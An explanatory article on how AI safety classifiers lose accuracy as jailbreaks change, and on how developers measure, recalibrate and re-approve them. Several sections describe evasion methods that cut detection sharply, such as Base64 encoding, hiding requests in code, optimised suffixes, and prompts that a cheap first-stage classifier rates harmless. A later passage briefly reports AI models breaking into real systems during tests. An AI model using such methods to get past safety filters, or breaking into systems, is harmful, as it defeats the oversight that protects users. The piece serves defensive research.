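# Detecting drift in AI safety classifiers as attacks change, and recalibrating and re-approving them

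## What a safety classifier does and what drift means

A safety classifier is a machine-learning model that scores how likely a piece of text is to be harmful. Companies that run large language models use these classifiers to score what users send and what the main model writes back, and they block some of that text. The harms include help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and child sexual abuse material. Developers also train the main model to refuse harmful requests, but Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) judged in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that current training methods are not robust enough for developers to rely on refusals alone. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes layering trained refusals, classifiers around the model, and a later offline search for abuse for GPT-6 Astra, the company's strongest model at the time.

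People who want the blocked material look for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works for many harmful requests. Because attackers keep inventing new jailbreaks, a classifier that did well in its launch tests can face attacks a few months later that are unlike anything in its training data. This is one form of drift, which is a change over time in the traffic, or in what counts as harmful, that can alter a classifier's error rates.

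### Where the classifier sits

The simplest place for a safety classifier is in front of the model, where it checks the prompt. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, put one classifier on the prompt and a separate one on the answer. As the model writes each token (a word or part of a word), the answer classifier estimates from the text so far how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. The system cuts the answer off once the estimate passes a set limit.

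Scoring the prompt and answer separately can miss harmful exchanges, because some answers look innocent without the question. Anthropic's next version therefore used an "exchange classifier", which scores the answer together with its prompt. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), paid outside testers attacked both designs. They found 13 serious jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts on the old one and 2 in 226,000 on the new one. Two jailbreaks are too few to estimate a rate reliably, but the difference is in the expected direction.

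A classifier sometimes needs more than one exchange to recognize harmful intent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes test conversations on self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals such intent, though the conversation as a whole may. OpenAI also has a safeguard that combines warning signs across several conversations. Classifiers may also check text that the user didn't type. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the checks on its Claude Fable models cover stored memory, files and web search results, so a document that someone else wrote can trigger a block.

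Some classifiers are full language models. Others are probes, very small classifiers whose input is the main model's activations, the internal numbers it already computes while processing text. Probes take almost no extra compute to run, but they depend on the main model.

### Scores, thresholds and what follows a flag

The classifier outputs a score. Someone must choose a threshold, and any item that scores at or above it is flagged. From here on, "filter" means the classifier, its threshold and the action that a flag triggers, taken together. Any of these parts can fail on its own. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, one attack looked at first like a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a software error that let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the classifier had flagged the answer.

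Developers commonly choose the threshold by deciding how much ordinary traffic they are willing to flag. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold of their exchange classifier so that it would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Kramár and colleagues instead chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of errors, in which a false flag on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack.

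A flagged request may be refused, but it may also go to a larger classifier, a weaker model or a human reviewer. In the production system that Cunningham and colleagues describe, a probe scores every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier, and only 0.05% of traffic is flagged for refusal. On the Fable models, most flagged requests fall back to a weaker model. Anthropic sends biology questions to Claude Opus 5 and requests for offensive hacking techniques to Opus 4.8, but it blocks attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning. OpenAI (2025) combines automated detection with human reviewers to identify and block harmful material. With Astra, OpenAI warns users that its checks may slow, pause or stop legitimate work.

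### Error rates, base rate and precision

The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the filter blocks. The false negative rate is the share of harmful items that it lets through. Lowering the threshold reduces the false negative rate but raises the false positive rate, and some developers accept this deliberately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the company blocks to miss fewer harmful ones.

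Two further quantities describe the traffic and the flags. The base rate is the share of all traffic that is harmful. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are harmful. Write *b* for the base rate, *p* for the false positive rate and *n* for the false negative rate. Then:

- share of traffic flagged = *b*(1 − *n*) + (1 − *b*)*p*
- precision = *b*(1 − *n*) / [*b*(1 − *n*) + (1 − *b*)*p*]

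A safety filter can have low error rates and still be wrong about most of the prompts it flags. Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day, 100 of them harmful, and its filter has a false positive rate of 0.1% and a false negative rate of 1%. The filter catches 99 of the 100 harmful prompts, but it also flags 0.1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, or about 1,000. Its precision is therefore 9%, meaning that about ten in eleven of its roughly 1,099 daily flags fall on people who did nothing wrong.

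If attackers find a new method and the false negative rate rises to 20%, the filter catches 80 harmful prompts and misses 20, twenty times as many as before. Daily flags fall from about 1,099 to about 1,080.

Nobody would notice the drop in flags. If harmless prompts set off the filter independently of one another, the daily number of false flags has a standard deviation of about 32 (roughly the square root of 1,000). Real traffic varies more than that because of weekends, school terms and product launches. A rise in the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.102% would also cancel the drop. Even a filter that caught no harmful prompts would raise about 1,000 flags a day.

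This is because, in the formula, a change in the false negative rate moves the flagged share by that change multiplied by the base rate, here 0.19 × 0.0001, or 19 prompts in a million. The hundred harmful prompts in the example are invented, but *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) also assumes that harmful inputs make up a negligible fraction of real traffic. Under that assumption, a developer can estimate the false positive rate almost directly from the share of traffic flagged, but cannot get the false negative rate in the same way from any count the filter produces in normal running.

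Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, make the same point about the block rate, noting that harmful traffic that a classifier misses is counted as passed. If new attacks add to the old ones instead of replacing them, the number of blocks does not fall. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, notes that a classifier whose accuracy has dropped from 95% to 80% gives no error signal until somebody judges the items, which may take days or weeks in production.

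### Changes in the inputs, the base rate and the meaning of harmful

The inputs can change while the rule for what is harmful stays the same, which statisticians call covariate shift. A change in prompt length is a common case. Kramár and colleagues trained one type of probe on short prompts about hacking, and it missed 9.98% of short attacks. When they placed similar requests in very long prompts full of computer code, it missed 87.88%. The same probe flagged 0.0% of long harmless prompts, so neither user complaints nor a jump in blocks would have revealed the problem.

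A probe's inputs can change even when users type the same prompts, because updating the main model changes the activations the probe reads. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) kept probes and thresholds fixed while replacing the underlying model. In the worst case, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. On the million-prompt service, that rate would mean about 150,000 false flags a day. False positives like these are easy to notice because they affect many people, who have every reason to complain.

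The base rate can also change by itself, which is called label shift. Harmful and harmless prompts each look the same as before, but their proportions change, perhaps because a news story has led more people to look for a dangerous recipe. The filter's error rates stay the same, but its precision and the number of prompts it flags change. The table shows the effects of label shift on the million-prompt service, both alone and combined with a weakened filter.

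| Situation | Harmful prompts | Caught | Missed | False flags | All flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 100 | 99 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,099 | 9.0% |
| False negative rate rises to 20% | 100 | 80 | 20 | 1,000 | 1,080 | 7.4% |
| Harmful prompts double | 200 | 198 | 2 | 1,000 | 1,198 | 16.5% |
| Both | 200 | 160 | 40 | 1,000 | 1,160 | 13.8% |

In the bottom row, the filter misses forty times as many harmful prompts as it did at launch. Flags and precision are both up, so a manager who saw only those two numbers might conclude that the filter had improved.

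What counts as harmful can also change, which can change the right decision about an old prompt even though its text and score stay the same. This is concept drift in the strict sense, though many writers use the term for every kind of drift. The developer often causes it. Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. By August, it had rewritten the classifier's rules to include detailed exemptions for harmless uses, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

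Rules can also become stricter. Sandoval and Topcu added a clause to a written policy that makes it a violation for an assistant to agree to help with something harmful, even if its answer contains nothing dangerous. On one of the study's two datasets, two existing classifiers trained to detect only harmful content caught violations of this clause about twelve percentage points less often than violations of the rules they were trained on. The policy change caused this gap, since the classifiers themselves had not deteriorated.

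### Drift that attackers cause

Much of the general literature on drift treats it as something like weather, a change that happens to the classifier and has nothing to do with it. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, argued that this picture fails once somebody is trying to get past the classifier, and they gave three marks by which adversarial drift differs from the ordinary kind:

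- Only the malicious class changes. Harmless users go on as before.
- The change depends on the deployed classifier, because attackers learn how it behaves and then work around it.
- The change aims to defeat that classifier. An altered attack that the classifier still catches has failed at its purpose.

Each of these makes detection harder. On the million-prompt service, a change confined to the malicious class affects only 100 prompts, so averages over all traffic barely move. Standard methods that work without labels compare the overall distribution of the data with an earlier one. Sethi and Kantardzic point out that such methods react to any change, including the many that do no damage. They can therefore raise false alarms when harmless users change their habits and still miss the attack. An attacker who studies the defences can also try to evade the drift detector.

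Attackers can probe a classifier by submitting inputs and watching what comes back, without seeing inside the system. Once the developer replaces the classifier, they can probe the new one, and the attacks they find will depend on its particular blind spots. A test set of last year's jailbreaks therefore measures how well the new classifier handles attacks on the old one. Sethi and Kantardzic add that a designer's choice of classifier gives some control over which kinds of drift are possible, so the designer can choose with later detection in mind.

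### Recalibration, retraining and re-approval

Recalibration changes the threshold, or the mapping from score to decision, and leaves the classifier's weights (the numbers it learned in training) unchanged. It works when the classifier still ranks harmful items above harmless ones and only the threshold is wrong. In the study by Shire and Kim, the probe's ability to rank prompts hardly changed even where the false positive rate rose fifteenfold. Resetting the threshold on a stored set of harmless prompts brought the false positive rate back to its target without new labels or training.

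If a new kind of attack scores as low as ordinary homework questions, no threshold will separate the two. The developer then has to retrain the classifier, changing its weights by training it on new data. A change in the rules can also require retraining. For the biology filter, Anthropic built new training data from the rewritten rules and retrained the classifier on it. Retraining takes more resources than recalibration and can damage what already worked, so Sandoval and Topcu's procedure first recalibrates by refitting a small correction layer that sits on top of the classifier and can reverse its verdicts. It retrains the classifier itself only if the correction layer still fails after a fixed number of labelled examples.

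Re-approval is the decision, based on stated evidence, that a changed filter may replace the one in use. It applies to a moved threshold as much as to new weights, since either can improve one error rate while worsening the other. Sandoval and Topcu include a simple version in their procedure. They test the repaired system on examples not used in the repair, and it fails if it catches noticeably less harm, or blocks noticeably more harmless material, than the system did before the drift. Outsiders can supply part of the evidence. When Anthropic replaced a cybersecurity classifier on Fable 5 in June 2026, researchers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards, according to Anthropic.

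## How much accuracy filters lose as attacks change

The numbers for the million-prompt service were invented. Measuring real decay in accuracy requires dated attacks, but privacy rules keep outside researchers from seeing chatbot companies' traffic. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a substitute dataset built from public sources, with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries dated from February to December 2023.

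### A detector left unchanged for nine months

Most of the jailbreaks come from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on them. Piet and colleagues recovered 188 archived copies of the site and found 76 usable templates, each with a slot for any harmful request. The archive records votes but not how often people used each template, so they simulated use by drawing ten jailbreaks for each day. On average, half the draws favoured the templates with the most votes, which a novice would find first. The rest favoured those gaining votes fastest, which an experienced user might be following. The draws produced 3,000 prompts.

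The other 900 or so come from JailbreakHub, a poorly labelled collection of prompts from Reddit, Discord and similar sites. Many of the 2,674 distinct prompts marked as jailbreaks were role-play stories or tricks that worked for only one request. Piet and colleagues discarded 1,036 with keyword searches and checked the rest by hand. The harmless queries come from WildChat and also needed cleaning. The researchers found 54 hidden jailbreaks among 1,200 queries that had drawn a toxic answer from a test model. They also added to each jailbreak that lacked a harmful request its own, so that a detector could not succeed by memorising common requests.

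At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a small language model fine-tuned only on the first month of data saw its false negative rate rise from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. A service that receives 100 harmful prompts a day would go from missing one every five days to missing five or six a day.

| Period | Missed at a 1% false positive rate | Missed at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Whole period after training | 2.0% | 4.2% |
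| Last month | 2.5% | 5.5% |

A steady climb from 0.2% to 5.5% would average about 2.9%, well below the 4.2% in the table, so the detector may have lost much of its accuracy early on. This is uncertain because the whole-period figures have a margin of two percentage points either way, and the last-month figures come from a single run. The strict threshold is also based on very little data. If the harmless queries are spread evenly, each month has about 2,000 of them, and a false positive rate of 0.1% means two false flags.

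The dataset includes only universal jailbreaks that people wrote by hand and that work in a single message, and Piet and colleagues note that other kinds may drift differently. The 3,000 JailbreakChat prompts all come from the same 76 templates, so many of them repeat the same ideas. The data is also from 2023, when chatbots and jailbreaks were much simpler.

Perhaps the study's most important limit is its assumption that attackers don't adapt to the detector. The people who wrote these prompts were trying to get past the chatbots' own safety training and had never encountered this detector. The result therefore shows how fast a detector loses accuracy when nobody is trying to evade it. A deployed filter that attackers can probe would probably lose accuracy faster.

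### Unfamiliar kinds of attack

A slow decline like this one depends on next month's jailbreaks resembling this month's. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested the case where they differ. They took 100 unsafe requests in plain English, disguised each in three ways, and gave all the versions to LlamaGuard-8B, a publicly released safety classifier from Meta.

| Form of the request | Share blocked |
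|---|---|
| Plain English | 72% |
| SmartGPT (cut into pieces that the model must join) | 50% |
| Code Chameleon (hidden inside program code) | 20% |
| Base64 (encoded as a string of letters and digits) | 12% |

Chance can't explain differences this large, even with only 100 requests. But Yang and colleagues report no false positive rate for this test, so the test doesn't show how well the classifier would do at a threshold a real service could use. They also counted every disguised prompt that got through, whether or not a chatbot would have understood and answered it.

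In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with a stated false positive rate. They tested MTK, a detector that reads the activations of the main model, here Llama-3, on 850 harmful requests with and without a suffix. The suffix is text that an attacker has optimised by computer to make the model comply. With its threshold set for a 5% false positive rate, MTK caught 96.9% of the requests without the suffix and 0.7% of those with it.

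A classifier learns the features that harmful prompts in its training data share. Most jailbreaks in *JailbreaksOverTime* are variations on a few themes, so a new one still has many of those features and the detector's confidence falls only gradually. That is why weekly retraining on the detector's own predictions worked well on this dataset. A request in Base64 has almost none of those features, and the classifier misses most such requests from the first day. Even with weekly retraining, the detector caught only 12% of prompts from GCG and 9% from AutoDAN, two automated attacks absent from its training data. Piet and colleagues give no false positive rate for that test.

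The average false negative rate can hide a jump of this kind. Let *q* be the share of harmful prompts that use the new method, and let *n*₁ and *n*₂ be the filter's false negative rates on the old methods and the new one. Then:

- overall false negative rate = (1 − *q*)*n*₁ + *q* *n*₂

Suppose the filter still misses 0.2% of the old attacks but misses 88% of the new one. Its overall miss rate reaches 5.5% when only 6% of harmful prompts use the new method. The unchanged detector reached the same average after nine months, but here anyone who learns the new method gets through almost nine times in ten. The average will keep climbing as word spreads, even if the attack doesn't change. A developer has to count misses separately for each method to anticipate this.

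Attackers can also switch from one known method to another, which changes the traffic but doesn't necessarily produce anything the filter can't handle. The alarm in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) is therefore meant to go off only when none of the known methods explains the recent attack prompts.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) wrote 145 new test prompts, many of which present a harmful request as ordinary business or research. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate classifier on public test prompts, scored 91.0% on those and 33.8% on the new ones. All nine classifiers in the comparison did worse on the new prompts, but some of these drops are misleading because the public set has a much larger share of harmless prompts (about 500 of 1,300, compared with 10 of 145). A classifier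 that lets nearly everything through therefore scores much better on the public set. LlamaGuard-3-8B's accuracy fell from 51.1% to 24.8%, but by the study's counts it caught roughly a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets.

Qwen3Guard's drop remains after this correction. By the same counts, it caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and about a third of the new ones. Young suspects that the public prompts leaked into its training data but says this can't be proved. Some of the misses may also reflect disagreement about what counts as harmful. For example, in one prompt a person who claims to work for a vendor asks how to get access to the company's vendor database. A reasonable policy might allow an answer.

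### Why the test data must be newer than the training data

Developers often train and test a classifier on random splits of one dataset, which can't reveal decay because both splits contain examples from every period. Malware researchers ran into this problem years before jailbreaks existed. *Transcend* (Jordaney, Sharad et al., 2017) pointed out that malware classifiers quickly go out of date, and proposed comparing the samples a classifier receives in use with its training samples to warn its owner before accuracy falls.

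In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) measured how much random splits overstate a classifier's performance on newer apps. They collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware, and tested two well-known classifiers, DREBIN and MaMaDroid. They scored each by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a classifier catches most of the malware and most of its flags are correct. With random splits, DREBIN scored 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83. When they trained the classifiers on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from 2015 and 2016, DREBIN scored 0.58 and MaMaDroid 0.32.

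This is because malware comes in families of closely related programs. With a random split, almost all the malware in the test set has a close relative in the training data. In real use, new families appear after training. Jailbreak templates follow much the same pattern, because people copy and modify the ones that work.

Pendlebury and colleagues set out three rules for a fair test. Every training example must be older than every test example, a rule they credit to earlier work. The harmful and harmless test examples must come from the same period, or the classifier may learn to tell old apps from new ones. The test data must also contain a realistic share of malware, because too much inflates precision. Following these rules can change which classifier looks best. MaMaDroid had the highest published score of three classifiers, up to 0.99, but came last in the time-ordered test. An extended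 version, *TESSERACT* (2024), adds that even retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time.

Most collections of attacks are undated. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that a single snapshot can't show drift, however it is split. *JailbreaksOverTime* is useful because its data is dated, and it satisfies the first two rules. Jailbreaks make up 17% of it, far more than in real traffic, but this matters little because false positive and false negative rates don't depend on how common jailbreaks are.

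A more serious worry is that the harmless queries in *JailbreaksOverTime* come from one source and nearly all the jailbreaks from others, so a detector can do well by learning what each source looks like. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) showed how strong this effect can be, using 18 datasets of harmful and harmless prompts. A classifier tested on new prompts from the datasets it was trained on had an AUC (the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one) of 0.997. When Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it, the AUC was 0.912. A second classifier, trained only to guess which dataset a prompt came from, was right 96.6% of the time. The 0.2% starting rate in *JailbreaksOverTime* may therefore make the detector look better than it is.

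### Real users and strict thresholds

Correct dates don't help much if the harmless test prompts differ from what people type. Tehabsim and colleagues tested this with four detectors that read a model's internal signals, four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and twelve kinds of published jailbreak. They set each threshold on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, aiming for a 5% false positive rate. On harmless prompts from real users, one of the detectors, MTK, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model. The other detectors mostly exceeded 5% too.

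Resetting the thresholds on real-user prompts brought false positives back to roughly 5%, but it also showed that much of the earlier success had come from flagging too many prompts. On Llama-2, MTK's average detection rate across the twelve kinds of jailbreak fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. At a 1% false positive rate, none of the four detectors averaged more than 41.6% on any model. At that rate, MTK on Llama-3 caught only 17.4%, despite an average AUC of 0.962.

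AUC (the "AUROC" of the paper's title) can look this good because it averages over every possible threshold, including many that no service could use. For one attack on Llama-2 with an AUC of 0.942, MTK caught 11.4% of attacks when the actual false positive rate was 5.4%, and all of them when it was 7.6%. Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting the detection rate for each kind of attack at a stated, low false positive rate, along with the false positive rate on realistic traffic.

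The study tests research detectors against attackers who don't adapt, and it doesn't track the detectors over time, so its figures are weak evidence of how fast a company's filter loses accuracy. They do show that updating a detector to catch one attack can make it worse at catching others. MTK scores prompts by comparing them with 1,600 stored examples, and the researchers replaced 200 of these with examples resembling the suffix attack. On Llama-3, at a 5% false positive rate, detection of that attack rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven attacks fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, after the same replacement, detection of the suffix attack fell from 43.8% to 32.4%, and the average for the others fell from 47.2% to 9.5%.

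## Measuring error rates on live traffic with labelled samples

The error rates in the last section come from labelled test sets. Live traffic has no labels, so a developer who wants to know how a filter is doing today has to sample real prompts and have people judge them against the written policy. The false positive rate is fairly easy to estimate this way, but the false negative rate is very hard to estimate.

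### Why missed attacks are hard to find

Suppose attackers have pushed the false negative rate on the million-prompt service to 20%. The filter flags 1,080 prompts a day, 80 of them harmful. If reviewers judge a random half of the flags, they find about 40 harmful prompts, and doubling that gives an estimate that is usually within 17 of the true number. The other flags, about 1,000, are false positives, so the estimated false positive rate is 0.1%, with an error of about 2% of that figure. At a minute per prompt, the 540 judgements take nine hours.

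The false negative rate also depends on the misses, the harmful prompts that the filter let through. The roughly 999,000 passed prompts include 20 misses. A random sample of 10,000 contains 0.2 on average, so about four samples in five contain none. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, reviewers have to judge about 150,000 prompts (roughly three divided by the share that are misses). That takes 2,500 hours, and one find gives very little information about the rate. Estimating the number of misses to within half its value takes about 16 finds, or 800,000 prompts.

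Some traffic can't be sampled. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reports on a tool for business customers whose conversations Anthropic does not retain. The tool helps these customers spot misuse while their data stays in their own cloud. Anthropic presumably can't draw its own random sample from those conversations, so an error rate measured on its other traffic may not apply to them.

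### Sampling where misses are likely

Reviewers find more misses if a second reader first picks out the passed prompts that look most suspicious. The second reader could be a larger model that is too slow to check every prompt before the user gets an answer. Suppose it picks out 10,000 of the day's passed prompts, containing 15 of the 20 misses. Reviewers who judge a random 2,000 of those would find three misses on average, compared with 0.04 if they drew the 2,000 from all passed prompts.

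Those three finds come from a lopsided sample, so the developer has to scale them up. Statisticians call the method stratified sampling. It divides the traffic into groups, samples each group at random, and multiplies each group's finds by the group's size over the number judged. Write *N* for the number of passed prompts in a group, *n* for the number judged and *m* for the number of those that turn out to be harmful. Let *C* be the estimated number of harmful prompts the filter caught. Then:

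- estimated misses *M* = the sum of *N* × *m* / *n* over the groups of passed prompts
- estimated false negative rate = *M* / (*M* + *C*)

| Group | Prompts | Harmful | Judged | Found on average | Each find counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,080 | 80 | 540 | 40 | 2 |
| Passed, picked out by the second reader | 10,000 | 15 | 2,000 | 3 | 5 |
| Passed, not picked out | 988,920 | 5 | 2,000 | 0.01 | 494 |

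On a typical day, reviewers find three misses in the middle group and none in the last. The estimate is then 15 misses and a false negative rate of 15/95, or about 16%, when the true rate is 20%. About one day in a hundred, reviewers find a miss in the last group. It counts as 494 misses and raises the estimated rate to 86%. The average number of misses is correct over many days, but a single day's total is too noisy to be useful, with a standard deviation of about 50 misses. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the last group.

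The last group still needs to be sampled, even though its prompts almost never turn out to be harmful, because the formula works only if every passed prompt has a known chance of being in the sample. Dropping the group would give five of the misses no chance of being included. Sampling it also guards against a more serious problem, a new attack that gets past both the filter and the second reader and so wouldn't change the count in the middle group. At 1,000 such prompts a day, the 2,000 judgements in the last group would find about two of them daily.

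Attackers may well find prompts like these. Cunningham and colleagues warned about a similar weakness in filters where a low-compute classifier selects which prompts go to a stronger one. An attacker can bypass the stronger classifier with a prompt that the first one confidently rates as harmless.

Selection can also fail without an attacker. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. An AI agent helped choose about 141,000 transcripts to scan but missed a set that should have been included. Staff found it in August while collecting files for an outside evaluator, and it contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then screened 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude read the 9.2 million that showed any. This found the same four incidents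 and no others as severe. These were test and training records, not user traffic, but even a small random sample of the transcripts left out of the first search might have shown that something was wrong.

A random sample of this size outside the selected group can rule out a disastrous miss rate, but it still can't confirm that the filter works well. Suppose reviewers judge 2,000 of those prompts every day for a month and find no misses, which is the most likely result. The 95% upper limit is then three misses per 60,000 prompts, or 49 a day. With the 15 in the selected group, the false negative rate could be as high as 44%.

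### Stronger models as labellers

A language model can judge far more prompts than people can, and general models often do so better than specialised filters. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* found that asking a general model whether a question was "harmful or not" largely outperformed the commercial filters it tested. Some of those filters caught almost nothing when the harmful question was encoded in Base64 or undisguised.

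A low base rate of attacks lowers the labeller's precision, just as it lowers the filter's. Suppose a model labels all 999,000 passed prompts, correctly flags 90% of the missed attacks, and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless prompts. It then flags 1,017 prompts, of which only 18 are attacks. Taking its labels at face value would put the filter's false negative rate at 93%.

People can check the model's positive labels by reading transcripts it flagged. Anthropic did this after a setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging for its contractors' chats. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent in the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest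 came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Reading flagged transcripts shows how often the model raised false alarms, but people also have to read some unflagged transcripts to learn what it missed.

### Correcting a model's labels with human ones

Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that combines many model labels with a few human ones. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which introduced the method, tested it on several real datasets. In every case, a confidence interval built from uncorrected model predictions missed the true value. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adds that treating predicted labels as real observations produces false positives in statistical tests, which would be false alarms in a drift monitor.

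The method needs a random sample that both people and the model have judged, and a larger set that only the model has judged. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* (2026) gives the formula in a general form. For missed attacks it becomes:

- estimated share harmful = *h* + λ(*u* − *j*)

Here *h* is the share of the human-judged sample that people call harmful, *j* is the share of that sample that the model calls harmful, and *u* is the share of the other prompts that the model calls harmful. λ sets how much weight the model gets. For any fixed λ, the estimate is right on average, however bad the model is, because the model's bias affects *u* and *j* equally and cancels out.

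Suppose people judge 2,000 of the group's 10,000 prompts and find 3 misses, while the model flags 8 of those 2,000 as harmful and 32 of the other 8,000. Then *h* is 0.15%, and *u* and *j* are both 0.4%. The estimate is 0.15%, or 15 misses in the whole group, the same as the human judgements alone would give. The model helps when the sample is unrepresentative. If the 2,000 happen to contain five misses instead of three, the model will usually have flagged more of the 2,000 as well, so *j* exceeds *u* and the formula removes part of the excess.

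The best λ here is about 0.3. At λ = 1 the model would add more noise than it removes, because five of its eight positive labels are wrong. With the best λ and plenty of unjudged prompts, the share of human labels that the model saves is roughly its precision multiplied by the share of harmful prompts it recognises. That is 38% here, but for the model that labelled all 999,000 passed prompts it is 1.8% times 90%, or under 2%. The method therefore saves a useful amount of human labelling only within a well-chosen group of prompts.

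*Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference* (2026) reports that the gains are often small or negligible in practice, partly because a model can be accurate on most of the data and fail systematically on the rest. A new kind of jailbreak could easily fall in the part where the model fails. Keeping the labelling model's probabilities instead of reducing them to yes or no may be an easy improvement, since *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) found that this choice can materially affect the corrected estimate's precision.

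All these corrections assume the human labels are correct. If reviewers wrongly label one in a thousand harmless prompts as harmful, a sample of 2,000 will contain about two false misses as well as the three real ones. A second person should therefore check every prompt labelled harmful.

### Models that assess their own conversations

Anthropic has started using the model that held a conversation to label it. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe how this works. After each of Claude's responses, the system adds a short instruction asking it to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude replies with:

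- whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, and what kind of harm
- a priority score for human review
- whether it refused
- one sentence explaining the assessment.

This takes little extra compute because the servers still hold the computations the model made while reading the conversation. The model only has to read the instruction and write a few tokens. The assessments should also get better as the models improve.

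At a 1% false positive rate, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier (a general model instructed to look for misuse) had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Both figures measure agreement with another model, not with human judges, so an attack that both self-assessment and the stronger classifier miss doesn't lower either figure.

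A 1% false positive rate would be far too high for blocking, because it would mean about 10,000 false flags a day on the million-prompt service. It is quite reasonable for choosing what people should read, and the selected group in the example is also 10,000. The 78% figure may be lower for attacks that have already got past a filter, because they could be harder to recognise than other harmful conversations.

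Since June 2026, self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods hadn't identified, and the company has used it to improve its other classifiers. These discoveries are probably better evidence of the method's value than the agreement figures.

The obvious objection to self-assessment is that the attacker has just persuaded the same model to help. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, argues that small moderation models reason poorly but haven't been exposed to the prompt in the same way. Self-assessment assumes that briefly reconsidering the request will break the attacker's framing. O'Shei expects companies to combine it with outside controls that the model's reasoning can't override.

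Some evidence suggests that reflection helps. In *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, models often answered questions that they had correctly identified as harmful. Claude 3.7 did so up to 30% of the time and Mistral Large more than half the time. A model that complies may therefore still be able to recognise the harm. However, both models are now old, and neither result involves an attacker who knows about the self-assessment and writes the prompt to sway it.

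Independent labels matter most when no other monitor is in place, because a jailbreak that also swayed the model's self-assessment would then go undetected. When self-assessment only decides which conversations people read first, such a jailbreak ends up among the conversations that weren't selected, where random sampling has a small chance of finding it.

### Late labels and repeated tests

Human judgements arrive days or weeks late, according to Leong. With a ten-day queue, the filter on the example service lets through another 200 harmful prompts before anyone judges the first. If reviewers clear the easy prompts first, the early results will make the filter look better than it is, so a developer should wait for a complete batch before estimating the error rate.

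Once labels arrive, the developer will want to check regularly whether errors have increased. Ordinary significance tests aren't suited to repeated checks. A 5% false alarm rate applies to a single check on a sample whose size was fixed in advance, and a year of daily checks creates 365 opportunities for a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated this using a standard test with a 10% false alarm rate. When they repeated the test as new data came in, the share of runs with a false alarm quickly passed 10%. Dividing the 10% among all the checks fixes this but makes the test much less sensitive.

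Their own method is a sequential test, which allows a check after every new label:

1. Use labelled data from before launch to calculate an upper limit on the original error rate.
2. As live labels arrive, keep recalculating a lower limit on the current error rate, with a formula that makes the limit valid at all times at once.
3. Raise an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit by more than a chosen tolerance.

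If the error rate never rises by more than the tolerance, the probability that the test ever raises an alarm stays below a level the developer chooses, however long the test runs. This holds even if labels arrive in late batches, and however the traffic changes, provided the judged items are independent of one another.

The test measures errors, so changes that do no damage don't trigger it. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on images of handwritten digits and then distorted the images in several ways. Only one distortion, moving the digits around, consistently raised the error rate by more than the tolerance of ten percentage points, although to a person it was arguably the mildest. Tests on unlabelled scores don't have to wait for human judgements, but they can't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones.

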